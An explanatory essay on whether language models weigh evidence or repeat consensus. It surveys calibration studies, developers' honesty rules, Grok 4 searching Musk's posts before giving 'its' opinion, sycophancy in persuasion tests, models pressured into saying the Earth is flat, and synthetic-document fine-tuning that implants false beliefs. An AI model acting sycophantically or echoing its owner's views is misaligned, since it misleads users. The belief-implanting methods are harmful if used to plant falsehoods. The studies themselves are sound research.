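That method needs an agreed answer key, which exists for trivia and exam questions but not for the origin of COVID-19. A developer could use the majority view of experts as the key, but that would calibrate the model's confidence to how likely experts are to hold a view. These measurements show that post-training can distort confidence, but they all come from questions with accepted answers, so they don't show whether it moves confidence on disputed claims toward consensus.

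### Teaching a stock reply

A model can also learn a phrase that suits almost any controversy, such as "experts disagree", "most experts agree" or "as an AI, I don't have opinions". Suppose half the raters believe a claim and half reject it, and each scores a reply +1 if it agrees with them and -1 if it contradicts them. A firm answer either way then averages zero, so "experts disagree" scores higher if every rater gives it 0.3. It would still score higher after a decisive study came out, as long as the raters hadn't read the study.

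A stock reply such as "experts disagree" can be true, since experts do disagree about many things. A user can recognise one by asking the model about claims with very different evidence behind them and seeing whether the wording stays the same.

Cautious wording is also weak evidence that a model is uncertain. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 replies from Claude, GPT and Gemini models to questions about ambiguous social situations, such as a misunderstanding between a teacher and a student. In 63 of the replies, the model used words like "maybe" or "it seems" but built the whole answer around one interpretation. Claude did this most often, in 22 of 24 replies. The study didn't include base models for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training caused the habit.

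### What developers ask a model to report

Some developers publish rules for how their assistants should answer. In its rules, Anthropic asks Claude to give its own assessment of a disputed fact, which may differ from that of official scientific or government bodies, and to express no more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic considers it dishonest to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy or placate someone, and calls this "epistemic cowardice".

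These honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true. They don't apply to performative assertions, which both sides know don't directly express the speaker's view, as in a persuasive essay written on request. Claude may also answer within a framework that is obvious from context. For example, it can explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, and the user can still ask whether it thinks tarot works. "Experts put it at 30 percent" and "I put it at 30 percent" are therefore different assertions, and Claude should make the second only if 30 percent is its own figure.

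Anthropic also gives Claude reasons not to share its views. Claude talks with very many people, so nudging them all toward its opinions could make their views more alike and weaken their independence. It may decline to give an opinion and still count as honest, so a user who gets no figure from Claude can't infer that it has none.

The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts more weight on an objective point of view. For factual questions, the assistant should use evidence from reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. When a topic has several perspectives, the assistant should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support".

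Widely accepted claims are usually well supported by evidence, but the independence test concerns the difference between acceptance and evidence. With the earlier collection of 100 documents, an assistant could give the claim nine-tenths of its answer if it weighed acceptance, or less than half if it weighed evidence. It is unclear from the passage which should count for more when they conflict, although the rule for factual questions favours evidence.

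OpenAI's examples of acceptable replies show that a first-person answer may reveal little about a model's own view. When a user asks "Do you believe in affirmative action?", the assistant may reply that it has no opinion, or that it believes the topic is complex, and then describe both sides. But if the company that built the application has told it to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, it should argue against the policy, and replying "I don't have any opinions on that" is a violation. When another user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, it says it is flipping an imaginary coin. These are mostly questions of value, on which OpenAI generally wants the assistant to take no stance. But a model that learns to answer "do you believe" this way could easily do the same when asked about a disputed fact.

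Anthropic asks its model for its own assessment of a disputed fact, while OpenAI asks its model to describe where the scientific support lies. Neither company tells its model simply to count opinions. An accurate description of the scientific support could still depend far more on evidence than on popularity, and a model trained on Anthropic's rule could learn only to sound as though it had weighed the evidence itself.

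Publishing a rule doesn't make a model follow it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but this is the developer's own description. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cautions that the Spec doesn't claim current models already behave perfectly as it describes. The rules also change. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 18, 2026 update that clarified, among other things, how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

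*SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit, tested how well 16 models from six developers followed their own developers' rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the best average, 84 percent on Anthropic's constitution of the time, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's rules. OpenAI's models did relatively well at presenting varied political opinions, while GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. The audit predates Anthropic's January 2026 constitution. An average over many rules is also weak evidence about any one of them, since a model could score 84 percent overall and still repeat the official position whenever it conflicts with the evidence.

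### Grok 4 and "What do you think?"

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025. The model could search the web and X, the social network Musk also owns, and it showed users some of its reasoning. Within days, users noticed that when asked for its own view on a controversial question, it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering.

The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. His question didn't mention Musk, but Grok searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict before answering "Israel". The Associated Press reported on the test that week and quoted Grok's displayed reasoning that Musk's stance could provide context because of his influence.

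Willison found nothing in Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, that told it to consult Musk. He suspected the behaviour was unintended. When he changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok didn't search for Musk's posts and gave a longer answer comparing the arguments. This suggested that the word "you" helped trigger the search for Musk's posts, but it was a single informal trial, and Grok's answers varied between runs.

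xAI gave a similar explanation on July 15. According to the company, when a user asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. It also knew that it was Grok 4 and that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic in order to align itself with the company. xAI changed the system prompt to tell Grok that its answers should come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

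If xAI was right, Grok went beyond the stock reply "As an AI I have no opinion," where an answer usually stops. It used its lack of an opinion as a reason to give the opinion of the person it most associated with itself. The result followed neither the evidence nor any broad consensus. In the terms of the independence test, one man's opinion moved the answer, and he had no special expertise on the subject.

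The explanation fits the searches and reasoning that users saw, but xAI didn't publish an experiment showing how Grok had acquired the habit. Willison's question was also about allegiance, so evidence couldn't have settled it as it might settle where a virus came from. The new instruction could stop Grok from searching for Musk's posts, which would remove one improper influence, but Grok's analysis would still depend on its training and on the other sources it found.

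### Judging an argument as its target or as an observer

Willison changed one phrase in one question. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026), a study of persuasion, made a comparable change in thousands of cases. The researchers used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one reply that had earned a delta and one reply to the same post that hadn't.

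Eight models judged every reply under two sets of instructions. In the first-person version, the model took the role of the original poster and judged whether the reply had changed its view. In the observer version, it took the role of an impartial outsider and predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's view. In both versions, the model had to answer yes or no and justify its answer.

Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave the same verdict both times on 41% of replies, the lowest share of any model, and GLM-4.7 did so on 90%, the highest. After correcting for chance agreement, scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. All eight models were harder to persuade as observers.

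Half the replies had earned a delta, so Gemini's error rates imply that it accepted about 80 percent of replies when playing the poster but predicted success for only about 20 percent as an observer. The two sets of verdicts could therefore have matched on at most about 41 percent of replies. Nearly every disagreement must have been a reply that Gemini accepted as the poster but, as an observer, expected to fail.

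Chance variation doesn't explain why Gemini's verdicts changed with its role. When the researchers repeated the first-person task, its verdicts matched from run to run at least 96 percent of the time. But changing GLM-4.7's role made little more difference than repeating the task, since its repeated first-person runs matched at least 87 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model playing the poster tends to give way because the argument is addressed to it. This would be a form of sycophancy, agreeing with the person in the conversation at the expense of accuracy, which earlier research has traced to preference training. As an observer, the model is under less of that pressure and tends to predict that persuasion failed. Humans show the opposite pattern, usually expecting others to be more easily influenced than themselves. The experiment didn't compare base and post-trained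 models, so the link to preference training remains a plausible interpretation.

The study's "first person" is also a role. A model told that it wrote a stranger's post is acting out the stranger's change of mind, and a model told to observe is predicting it. Neither set of instructions included a question about whether the claim was true, how likely it was, or what experts believed. The range from 0.41 to 0.90 therefore doesn't measure how well a model's own credence matches its report of other people's. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the model for both figures about the same claim.

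The result does show that the same argument can get opposite verdicts depending on the role the model answers in. Asking "has this changed your view?" is therefore a risky way to find out how strong a model judges an argument to be. About 28 percent of the posts made factual claims, and the researchers found no sign that the change of role affected those differently from claims about values or policy.

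## What moves a model's answer when evidence and opinion are changed separately

Changing the role a model plays can reverse its verdict on an argument, but this doesn't show whether evidence or opinion produced the verdict. Researchers can apply the independence test by training the model further on text they have written, or by putting chosen evidence and opinions into its prompt. Few experiments have fully separated evidence from opinion.

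### Writing a false fact into the training text

Synthetic-document fine-tuning trains a model on thousands of generated documents that take a false claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it in *Believe It or Not* to test how deeply a model can come to believe such a claim. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. A language model then wrote and revised documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. In most experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, or about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

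The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, at four levels of plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in that data contradicted them. Others concerned earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022. A third group was technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible group contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law instead of an inverse square law.

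A model can recite a claim without using it, so many of the tests were indirect. One false claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety protocols in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends partly on how hot the ovens run. They also challenged the claims directly. They told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim was true, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns.

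The trained models used most of the claims in the indirect tasks and defended them in debate with details from the invented documents. Warning them about false training lowered their belief only slightly. When the researchers put the same claims in a persuasive system prompt instead, the models also used them in indirect tasks, but often abandoned them when challenged. Even after training, the models easily abandoned the least plausible claims. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

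Slocum and colleagues also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. Standard probes classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to find the false ones. These probes detected most of them, but missed every claim about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a claim this way doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have picked up on quirks in the synthetic documents, including more words for surprise than in ordinary web text.

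These documents changed evidence and opinion together. They asserted the claim thousands of times and described findings and reasons that would have supported it if genuine. Both a model that repeats the consensus of its training data and one that weighs evidence carefully and trusted the documents would have moved toward the claim.

Some variations on the experiment come closer to an independence test. In one, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of prompts used to generate them. Greater variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim but greatly improved its use of the claim in indirect tasks. In another, they kept the amount of training the same but repeated a smaller set of documents. This worked about as well for the more plausible claims, but for one of the least plausible, the rate of belief fell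 from 80 to 50 percent when the model trained on 2,000 documents many times instead of 40,000 once.

A model that only counted assertions would respond equally to both collections, so something else affected the response. That may have been evidence, but varied text can also teach a network to use a claim in more contexts without giving any new reason to accept it.

The researchers also rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were real and well known, fictional, or missing. This made no difference to what the models believed. In the earlier experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, models learned to favour sources with a good record, but those sources disagreed with one another. Here every new document supported the same claim, so the models may have had no reason to weigh the sources' reputations.

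### Why implausible facts resist

A model that rejects the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law might be using evidence, since its training text describes the orbits of planets, which would look very different under such a law. But that text also states the inverse square law an enormous number of times, so a model that only repeats the consensus would reject the claim too.

Slocum and colleagues found that the probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions partly predicted which claims it would come to believe. On most tests, that probability explained nearly 60 percent of the variation between claims. This fits both explanations, because the initial probability reflects the model's confidence, whatever its source. Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and for the least plausible claims it kept increasing with more. This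 also fits both explanations. A model that repeats the consensus needs more new text when there is more old text to outweigh, and a model that weighs evidence needs more of it when it starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against a claim than when it starts at 10 to 1.

How often a claim appears across all the training text can't fully explain a model's answer, though. Recipes that bake cakes at 350°F must be very common in the trillions of tokens used for pretraining. Yet after training on the synthetic documents, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B described 350°F as common advice in one answer and still gave 450°F. Fine-tuning gives recent text far more influence than its share of the total, so 40,000 documents can outweigh much more earlier text.

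To test whether a model weighs a claim, researchers could choose pairs of facts that the training text states equally often but that differ in how many other facts depend on them. If the model more often rejected claims that contradicted the better-connected fact, frequency couldn't explain the difference. Krestnikov's small models did somewhat better at rejecting a false rule when its results had to pass a check from another area of mathematics, which is some reason to expect this result. Without such a comparison, a model's resistance to an implausible claim is weak evidence that it has weighed the claim.

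Training can also make a model more likely to accept claims in general. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about as many as 10,000 false claims, with each document preceded by its claim in a marked part of the prompt. They then put new false claims in the same place. They counted a response as belief only if it acted on the claim and neither the answer nor the reasoning mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the original model met this standard 9 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 other claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

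The model had learned to treat a sentence in the marked position as part of its existing knowledge, even though the prompt gave no more evidence for the new claims and quoted no more people who believed them. When the original model processed a false claim, its internal activity pointed toward words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, that signal almost disappeared when the claim stood in the marked position. The belief was still weaker than one implanted by training on that claim alone, especially when a user pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger strengthened it with a further stage of training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt, but they caution that training directly on part of their measure makes it harder to trust.

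### A belief the training text hardly states

Training text can also change a model's beliefs without stating them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open-weight models on brief reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set came from the point of view of someone with a single belief about themselves, either that they were worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the replies.

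The researchers then gave the models everyday situations with six possible replies, one for each belief, and recorded which reply each model rated most probable. They tested kinds of questions the training hadn't covered, such as how the model would cope with a problem or explain its cause. Before training, the models chose each belief 16.7 percent of the time on average. Training on a belief raised that rate by 14 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. Training on neutral replies to the same situations didn't reproduce the effect.

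The change affected the models' factual answers as well as their descriptions of themselves. On factual questions that they could answer correctly, models trained on the "incapable" reactions said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the "capable" ones. A late bus is no evidence about whether a model knows a fact, and the training text rarely said that the model was incapable, so the answers changed because of an attitude implicit in the text.

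Presenting the reactions as somebody else's thoughts weakened the effect but didn't remove it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the reactions were the model's own replies and 16.5 points when they were the thoughts of a person called Sam. Writing that presupposes a view of a disputed fact plausibly has a similar influence, but Wu and colleagues tested beliefs about people, mainly the self, so their results don't establish this.

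### Changing opinion while the evidence stays the same

Experiments with prompts can separate evidence from opinion more cleanly. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models yes-or-no questions and added a sentence reporting how others had answered, for example that nine domain experts had all said no. The answers came from unanimous groups of one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models, and each group had a 50 percent chance of being right. The question and any accompanying passage stayed the same, so only the reported opinion changed.

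The questions came from BoolQ (reading comprehension), StrategyQA (multi-step reasoning) and ETHICS (moral judgment), with 300 from each. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer without advice, and how often they gave it when nine advisers had all given it. The first column shows a range because the four models differed.

| Question set | Wrong without advice | Wrong after nine other models | Wrong after nine experts |
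|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 10–12% | 16.0% | 36.5% |
| StrategyQA | 4–11% | 15.5% | 39.0% |
| ETHICS | 13–38% | 38.7% | 63.9% |

Advisers described as friends had about as much influence as those described as other models. In the researchers' regression, calling the advisers experts instead of other models multiplied the odds of agreeing with them by about 2.7. Going from one adviser to nine had a smaller effect, multiplying the odds by about 1.4, assuming the regression used natural logarithms.

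When an expert and another model gave opposite answers, the models changed their earlier answer, given without advice, in only 7 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the question set. Between 81 and 95 percent of those changes were toward the expert's answer.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers could also measure the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly. On BoolQ, nine mistaken experts moved the log-odds toward their answer by 7.97, compared with 3.70 for other models and 2.31 for friends. If nine independent advisers are each right with probability *q*, Bayes' rule gives a shift of

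9 × log[*q*/(1 − *q*)].

The measured shifts correspond to treating experts as right about 71 percent of the time, other models 60 percent and friends 56 percent. These figures are rough, because post-training can distort token probabilities, but they show that the model gave the groups very different weight.

This weighting isn't necessarily a mistake. The advisers were right only half the time, but the models received each question separately, so they had no way to learn this. Deference is harder to defend on BoolQ, where the prompt includes a passage that the model can check the advice against. The experiment shows that opinion can change an answer while the evidence stays fixed, but Bajaj and Tiganj never varied the evidence, so the results can't show how the two effects compare.

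### Changing the evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied the evidence and didn't report any majority opinion. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of supporting text and asked for an answer and a confidence. These are the averages for a set of science questions:

| Text in the prompt | GPT-3.5 confidence | GPT-4o confidence | GPT-4o accuracy |
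|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Sound evidence | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Sound evidence plus some contradicting it | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Right answer reached by luck or bad reasoning | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Misleading evidence | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Sound evidence raised confidence, as Bayes' rule requires. Irrelevant text lowered it, though it should have had no effect. In the fourth row, the most revealing about echoing, the text gave the right answer but supported it with something like a guess or a vague memory, and GPT-4o's accuracy still rose from 0.73 to 0.88. Its confidence fell slightly, so it often seems to have adopted the answer while giving the poor reasoning little weight.

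On a set of arithmetic problems, misleading working raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 percent. In all these tests, confidence refers to whichever answer the model gave, and that answer could change with the evidence, so the averages don't measure its confidence in one fixed claim.

In a second task, Kim and colleagues wrote pairs of texts that both gave the correct answer but differed in the strength of their support. One text might cite a controlled experiment and the other a casual observation, or one might come from an authoritative source and the other from an anonymous post. The models stated higher confidence with the stronger text. Since both texts asserted the same answer, the number of assertions can't explain the difference. The models could still have been responding to scientific-sounding wording without judging the quality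 of the evidence.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are also old models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested how newer ones combine a supporting finding with a refuting one of equal strength. Under Bayes' rule, the joint effect of two independent findings on the log-odds should equal the sum of their separate effects. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol's odds differed from those the rule gives by a factor of about 1.06, and Claude Opus 5's by about 1.43. Both differences are fairly small, but a model could combine findings correctly and still misjudge how strong each one is.

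### Arguments that carry both

In ordinary use, evidence usually reaches a model along with information about who believes it. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) tested nine models on 107 contentious issues, using human-written arguments from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website. The models took a side when given no arguments, arguments for only one side, three arguments for one side and one for the other, and equal numbers for both. The researchers kept the wording of the questions neutral and shuffled the order of the arguments.

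Every model changed its stance on many issues, and Grok 3 did so most readily. But the models often began with a firm position, with at least 95 percent of the answers given without arguments favouring the same side in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue. Every model that completed the full set also had some issues on which even one-sided arguments did not move it. Such arguments occasionally backfired, as when Llama 3.1 8B shifted 12.2 percent toward banning TikTok after reading only arguments against a ban.

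Going from a balanced set of arguments to a three-to-one majority adds both reasons for one side and people who hold that view, so either could explain the shift in the model's answer. Many of the issues are also matters of value or definition, such as whether golf is a sport, so evidence would not settle them.

The experiment is more informative about refusals. When given no arguments, Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side 83.3 percent of the time on gun control and 68.9 percent on sanctuary cities. It refused far less often when given arguments, even balanced ones. Balanced arguments gave the model no clear reason to prefer one side, so the refusals probably reflected trained reticence more than the lack of a view.

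### Pressure that carries neither

A model's answer can also change when neither the evidence nor the balance of opinion has changed. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of five basic facts: that the Earth is round, that evolution happened, that people landed on the Moon, that 2 + 2 = 4, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Over 20 turns, the user asked the model to trust them as a friend, exploited its earlier concessions, or argued that a system trained on text can't verify anything. The user gave no specific evidence against the facts.

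The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. They got every model to reverse or suspend its position on at least some of the facts. One DeepSeek model said the Earth was flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted appeals to friendship but eventually gave way to arguments about whether they could know anything.

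These results are less dramatic than they sound. Each model had five conversations about each fact, and the researchers counted a turn as a failure if the model gave way in any of the five. Each model therefore had 100 opportunities to fail on each fact. If each opportunity carried an independent 1 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 63 percent. Turns in a conversation aren't independent, but the calculation shows why one failure needn't mean that a model abandons a fact easily. Suspending judgment also counted as giving way, and some models returned to the correct answer later in the conversation. Sokol and colleagues didn't test people under the same conditions.

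The user's demands were still enough to change the answers. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models often continued to assert implanted falsehoods after an opponent in a debate pointed out real contradictions. The two studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that how firmly a model defends an answer is a poor guide to how well the evidence supports it.

### Crossing evidence with opinion

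To compare evidence and opinion properly, an experiment would have to vary both for the same disputed claim. It could give the model a summary of the evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 3 for or against the claim, and a survey in which either a quarter or three-quarters of experts accept it. Suppose the model starts with even odds, and the survey deserves to change the odds by a factor of 2 in the direction of the majority. The three kinds of credence would then come out as follows:

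| Evidence | Experts accepting the claim | Echo | First-order credence | All-things-considered credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Against | 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| For | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| For | 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

A model that repeats the majority view and one that judges the evidence itself give the same answer whenever the evidence agrees with the majority, so they can be distinguished only in the middle two rows, where the evidence and the majority disagree. The prompt would also have to specify whether the experts had already seen the evidence.

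Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, came close to this design. They showed six models an invented workplace conversation in which four sources estimated a figure such as customer retention. They varied how one source supported its estimate and how many of the other three agreed with it. The support ranged from a bare claim to a sound method with valid statistics, and one version paired the same sound method with impossible statistics.

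In one case, a sample of 2,400 gave a retention rate of 75 percent with a 95 percent confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide. The usual formula gives a width of

2 × 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25/2,400) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 points, so the reported interval was nearly 60 times too narrow. All six models identified this flaw at least 95 percent of the time when they reviewed the claim by itself.

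In the conversation, however, it made little difference whether the source's statistics were valid or impossible. The researchers scored each model's estimate from 0, if it matched the other sources, to 1, if it matched the source under test. When that source stood alone, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, 0.58 against 0.48. Opus questioned the impossible interval in only 15.4 percent of its reasoning about retention, and still endorsed the source in 65 percent of those cases.

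The models gave little weight to methods that made no sense for the subject, even when the description was full of technical terms, but they largely ignored whether the numbers in the evidence were possible. This weakens the encouraging result from the older Bayesian tests, since a model can state more confidence after reading about an experiment without having checked it.

Pradhan and Goley also gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for. They concluded that the checklist made models generally more sceptical rather than more discerning. However, the figures for Opus suggest some improvement in discernment. Its score fell by 0.39 with impossible statistics and by 0.18 with valid ones, widening the gap between them from 0.01 to 0.22. For Qwen 32B, the checklist increased reliance on both kinds of statistics.

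Opinion also mattered. Pradhan and Goley traced how information moved through the networks and found that the description of a method had a strong influence in the early layers, but agreement among the sources weakened that influence in later layers. A majority could therefore reduce the effect of evidence that the model had already processed.

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested whether models' choices change when several reports share one origin. They gave the models invented scenarios with conflicting reports and varied the sources' past accuracy, the quality of the current evidence, and whether the reports rested on independent observations. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the choices of five of the 13 models.

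| Model | Swapping the sources' records | Evidence quality | Independence of the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 |

All five models could say which source had the better record at least 98.8 percent of the time, so the differences came from how they used the information. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were very sensitive to whether reports were independent. A model needs this skill to weigh evidence when 90 documents copy one study. GPT-6 Sol scored 0.7 but may still have this skill, because it had to choose one side. If it always followed the source with the better record, nothing else could change its choice. Asking for a probability instead might have revealed a smaller effect.

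Instructions can change these habits. When the researchers gave two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters an explicit principle for weighing sources, the models' sensitivity to past accuracy rose by 39.2 and 47.2 points. Even irrelevant features affected other models' choices. Changing the order of the text shifted Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 43.7 points.

Repetition that adds no new source is another irrelevant feature. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) separated it from a true majority by comparing prompts that merely repeat a claim with prompts in which two social-media users contradict a government registry. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites one finding that repetition can reverse the preference for credible sources in 13 open-weight models, and another that several paraphrases of one argument can outweigh documents that offer distinct support. Models that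 behave this way fail the part of the independence test that uses copies.

The experiments by Pradhan and Goley and by Zhang and colleagues used invented situations, so the models had learned no consensus about them in training. The models also had to give an estimate or a choice rather than a credence in a disputed claim. A fuller test would use a real controversy and have the model give a probability for the claim under each combination of evidence and opinion. To extend the test to training, researchers could train copies of one model on two collections of synthetic documents. Both collections would have the same number of documents for the claim and the same number against it, with more on one side than the other. The majority's documents would rest on a single study in one collection and on many independent studies in the other. If the copies then gave the claim different probabilities,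 the number of assertions couldn't explain the difference.

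## When long reasoning overturns what experts believed

Evidence and opinion are rarely easy to separate in real disputes. Two mathematical results from 2026 are useful here because language models helped reach conclusions that nobody had published. One of these conclusions contradicted what most experts in the field seem to have believed.

### What written steps add

When a model answers immediately, it draws on what people have written about the question. Owain Evans describes the result as roughly a weighted average of their answers. When the model uses a chain of thought, it can also draw on its own earlier steps, so its conclusion can rest on statements that appear nowhere in the training text.

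Suppose hundreds of web pages credit an engineer with a bridge that opened in 1871, and a few unrelated pages give her birth year as 1860. A model asked who designed the bridge will probably name her if it answers at once. If it first writes down the two dates, it can work out that she was about eleven when the bridge opened and doubt the attribution, even though none of the pages states that she was too young.

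A mistake in reasoning can also lead a model to depart from its sources, so departing from them is not an achievement in itself. If each of 50 steps has a 98 percent chance of being right and nobody catches any mistakes, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. Long reasoning therefore depends heavily on finding errors along the way.

The model's written steps also don't always cause its answer, and when they don't, changing one of them would leave the answer the same. A sound argument is good evidence for its conclusion whatever produced it, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached that conclusion.

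### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a line give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős saw that a finer grid gives more. As Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains, a grid with points 1/5 apart gives each point 12 others at distance 1 instead of four, because some points diagonal to it are also at that distance (3² + 4² = 5²). A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16.

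By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős got about

*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better. To prove him wrong, someone had to find a fixed number *δ* above zero, and larger and larger arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs.

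According to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), perhaps most experts believed the conjecture. They had reason to, since nobody had substantially improved on Erdős's grid in almost 80 years, and mathematicians had proved that a similar limit holds for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. A model that repeated the consensus would have leaned toward the conjecture, and so would one that read the published evidence carefully.

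On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The company described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics, and had been testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances* includes the prompt, which another AI system had written. The prompt defined the problem and asked for a complete proof that the conjecture was either true or false, without indicating which to expect. An AI grading system rated the answer very likely correct before the company's mathematicians examined it, and outside number theorists then confirmed the proof.

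The construction extends Erdős's grid, whose points can stand for numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes break into factors in this number system, such as 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying a factor of 5 by a factor of 13 in different ways gives the diagonals of length √65, so using more primes gives each point more neighbours at distance 1.

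Erdős kept this number system and used more primes as his grid grew. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and uses larger and larger number systems, in which those primes break into more and more factors. Number theorists already had the tools to show that suitable systems exist. The points form a regular lattice in a space with many dimensions. The proof projects the points inside a bounded region onto a plane, choosing steps that still have length 1 afterward.

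If the space has *f* dimensions, each one a complex number, the proof finds positive constants *B* and *g* such that the arrangement has at most e^(*Bf*) points, and each point has on average at least e^(*gf*) others at distance 1. Since *n* is at most e^(*Bf*), e^(*gf*) is at least *n*^(*g*/*B*). Counting each pair once, the number of pairs is at least

½ × *n* × *n*^(*g*/*B*) = ½ *n*^(1 + *g*/*B*).

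The exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount however large *n* gets, which contradicts the conjecture. The original proof didn't include a value for that amount, but Sawin (2026) soon showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that an exponent of 1.014 is possible.

### What the published reasoning contains

OpenAI published what it describes as the model's verbatim final answer, but only a summary of the longer reasoning behind it. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that outside experts had seen only an edited version of that reasoning. Even the unedited text might omit important work. The mathematician W. T. Gowers, who contributed to the paper by Alon and colleagues, suggests that a lot of "actual thought" may go on behind each step the model writes.

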